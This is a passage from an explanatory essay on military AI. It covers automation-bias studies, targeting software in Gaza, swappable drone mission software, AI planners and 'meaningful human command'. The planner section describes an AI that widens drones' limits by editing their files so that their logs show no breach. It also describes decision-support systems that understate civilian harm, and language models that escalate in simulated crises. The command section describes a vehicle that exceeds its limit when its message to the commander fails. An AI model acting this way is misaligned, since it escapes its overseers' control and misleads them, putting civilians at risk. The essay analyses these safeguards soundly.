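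A study of serving personnel found more distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, who describes these results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

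People who are reluctant to approve strikes may still miss the machine's mistakes. Someone who rejects a tenth of all recommendations at random is averse to the software but stops only a tenth of its wrong attacks. The approvals also depended on things unrelated to the evidence. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary below the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

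*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Australia in which officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried a label like those produced by recognition software, and the label was sometimes wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the 54 cadets in the first round, or on the 27 in a second round with blurred films.

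The second group was so small that the study could have missed a real effect. In the study's model, decisions about a blurred figure in uniform with a rifle are correct 90% of the time with a correct label, 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. The cadets were also an unreliable safeguard. When a clear film with a wrong label showed a figure in uniform raising an oddly shaped camera, their modelled chance of holding fire was only 32%, and a correct label would have made little difference.

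None of these experiments reproduces the job of supervising a weapon in automatic mode. In that mode the weapon attacks unless somebody intervenes, so the typical error is failing to intervene. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such errors. They also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with an erratic one. If a weapon picks a wrong target once in 10,000 attacks, its supervisor may never have seen a mistake before having to stop one.

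Having a second person present may help less than hoped. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who received wrong cues from an automated system. These crews followed wrong cues more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked to each other less before deciding.

Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiment. Another comment on Schneier's post quotes *Black Box Warfare* on Lavender, a system that listed more than 37,000 people as targets in the first weeks. According to the reports it cites, some operators approved a name in as little as 20 seconds. The Israeli military says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and does not identify terrorists. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence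 that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators were applying a threshold that their superiors had set rather than deferring to a machine.

### Changing the limits on purpose

The best-documented case of people loosening a limit also comes from Gaza, though it involves strikes that people approved rather than autonomous weapons. In 2014 the Israeli military accepted one civilian death in a strike on a senior militant, a former legal adviser to the military told the NZ Herald. In the war that began in 2023, it accepted about 15 for a low-ranking member of Hamas, according to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies. The military says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. Nobody had to change any software to permit these deaths, and such an order would be no harder to carry out with a self-targeting weapon.

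The Patriot is the clearest case involving an automatic weapon. The Army dropped its early guidance against the automatic mode because of Scud missiles. Horowitz and Kahn write that by 2003 organisational practice "defaulted towards the automated settings", although Iraq was firing few missiles. The Army had kept the wider limit after the reason for it had largely gone.

The people in charge also tighten limits. After the two Patriot accidents, the US Air Force made crews get approval before firing. In Afghanistan in 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander, restricted air strikes on houses because he thought civilian deaths were losing the war. Buyers of a South Korean sentry gun demanded an approval step before any accident had happened. These examples suggest that commanders tighten a limit when mistakes kill their own troops or damage their campaign. Civilians on the enemy's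 side are protected in this way only while the commander thinks their deaths affect the outcome.

Small steps are hard to police because the Pentagon requires a new review only after a substantial change. Suppose an army enlarges a drone's search area by 20% a month, and no single increase looks substantial. After a year the area is almost nine times as large (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9). If the army also lowers the threshold for identifying a target, so that the drones mistake 2% of ordinary vehicles for targets instead of 0.1%, they will make about 180 times as many such mistakes, provided that they search the whole area and traffic is equally dense throughout. Reviewers can catch this only if they compare each new version with the one they first approved, rather than with last month's.

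An army can also do far more damage without changing any limit. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or reach them all. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that targeting software removes this restraint. In their illustration, human analysts find 100 targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If 5% of the targets were wrong in both cases, the mistakes would rise from five a year to about 900.

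One possible remedy is to presume that a strike based on such software is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Shereshevsky concedes that this could encourage the defender to hide among civilians. He also says that the argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

### Do narrow weapons stay narrow?

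A drone's owners can replace the software that decides what it does, and the US Air Force is designing aircraft to make this easy. On 24 February 2026 the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril builds to fly alongside crewed fighters, changed its mission software in mid-air. It completed a set of test manoeuvres with Shield AI's Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's Lattice and repeated them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that the drone had flown with an air-to-air missile within two days of that test.

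The swap works because the Air Force has separated the flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable and safe, from the mission software, which one officer called "essentially the pilot in the seat". A common standard lets any approved mission program run on any compatible aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier and to change tactics quickly across the whole fleet.

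The Air Force ordered the YFQ-44A and a rival jet from General Atomics into production in June and wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, Hindustan Times reports. In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level tactical instructions in flight, and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out, which is already well beyond what a stimulus-response weapon does.

Changing mission programs often makes it harder to know how such an aircraft will behave. If three mission programs each ran on two types of aircraft and changed every three months, there would be 24 combinations a year. Showing that each combination has a breach rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a breach, or 72,000 in total. But keeping mission programs separate from the flight software could also help to hold the limits. If engineers put the permitted area and the recall order into the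 flight software, and gave that software control over weapon release, a new mission program could not override them. The Air Force describes the flight software as protecting the aircraft, and it is unclear whether it will also protect people on the ground.

### A planner above the reflexes

A narrow weapon can stay unchanged while a more general system takes over deciding where to send it. The incentive for this is strong, because CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone, including the pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine's Delta software already combines reports from drones, satellites and microphones, and tracks which unit is flying what. CSIS expects software at this level to eventually make decisions at every step from detection to attack.

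Scout AI's test in California is still the clearest public example of general AI in this role. A large model directed smaller ones on a vehicle and several drones. The Chinese swarm may work differently, since the broadcast mentioned only an algorithm that lets the drones plan their flight paths when an enemy jams them.

Planning software could widen drones' limits if it can edit their mission files. Suppose an officer tells the software to destroy 20 rocket launchers by dawn, using drones that each carry a map, a timer and a threshold. The software calculates that the drones will probably find only 12 launchers within the permitted area. Enlarging the area or lowering the threshold would bring it closer to its goal. Each drone would then obey the limits in its edited file, and its log would show no breach, even though the software had breached the original limits by changing them.

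Engineers can prevent this particular failure by letting the planner choose routes and times but having each drone reject any new limit without an officer's digital signature. The planner could still influence the officer, however. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems may give operators the answers they want, for example by underestimating the harm to civilians when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. An officer who knows the situation only from the planner's summary would have little reason not to sign.

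IAPS also points to research on simulated nuclear crises, in which advanced language models tended strongly to escalate when time was short. This tendency could make a flash war more likely. Truck-hunting drones hardly react to each other, but a planner can respond to the loss of one truck by ordering three strikes. If the other side's planner does the same, the attacks grow until someone stops them or the drones run out, even though the drones themselves still act by simple reflex.

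### Will competition wear control down?

Many officers want to keep people in control because they expect to fight better that way. Scharre says that senior American officers commonly insist on a human "in the loop" because they know that AI makes mistakes and that nobody can test it against everything an enemy will do. People can also act on vague orders. An officer can tell a soldier to defend himself but not to start a war, and Scharre doubts that a machine would weigh the consequences the same way. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, makes a similar argument from economics. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, because predictions need both to be useful.

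The opposing view starts from a question Scharre attributes to Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary: how would the United States respond if rivals adopted "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster? Scharre sees strong pressure to take people out of the loop in at least some situations, and says the outcome will depend on what works in battle. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every autonomous attack it makes, so an army that waits falls behind in experience as well as speed.

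Both views can be right, because they mostly concern different decisions. A general who doesn't know where the army's drones will be tomorrow cannot plan an offensive, so commanders have a selfish reason to keep control of where and when drones operate. They have much less reason to insist that someone approve each target, since that takes operators and a radio link, and hitting the wrong truck rarely loses a battle. Competition is therefore likely to weaken approval of individual targets first, and that approval protects the driver of a civilian truck inside the permitted area.

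### Control or command?

Campaigners and diplomats have long asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they haven't agreed on what it means. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, identify four common elements in earlier definitions. Operators need enough training to make informed decisions, and the means and time to intervene. The weapon must be predictable and well tested, and someone must be accountable for it from design to disposal.

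Hepworth and colleagues think this standard asks for too much intervention, because an enemy can jam the link that control depends on, and waiting for a person loses the speed that autonomy was meant to provide. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on the way many Western armies treat junior officers. A commander states the purpose of the mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate, human or machine, decides how to carry it out. The researcher Kate Devitt had earlier used the same name for a proposal closer to the advance instructions that patients write about their future medical care.

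Armies trust junior officers with such freedom because they share training, loyalties and fear of punishment. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust with a machine isn't possible, and that nobody has yet worked out how to turn a commander's intentions into reliable guardrails. They also warn that soldiers may mistake a fault for a personality. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, and the soldiers start to treat it like a dog.

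The paper illustrates the idea with an unmanned vehicle that is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, with orders to consult the commander about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%, the vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, and it goes ahead anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and the paper treats this as competent initiative. That is probably right for an ambulance, but an armed drone that reasoned the same way would exceed its limit exactly when nobody could stop it, and the commander's later approval or disapproval would make no difference to the people it had hit.

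Stimulus-response weapons cannot show initiative of this kind, because they do not understand the commander's purpose and so cannot judge that it outweighs a limit. The commander chooses the area, time period and target profile before launch, and accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon attacks within those limits. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of people responsible for a deployment, which is fair as long as the limits are tight enough for the commander to foresee what the weapon might hit.
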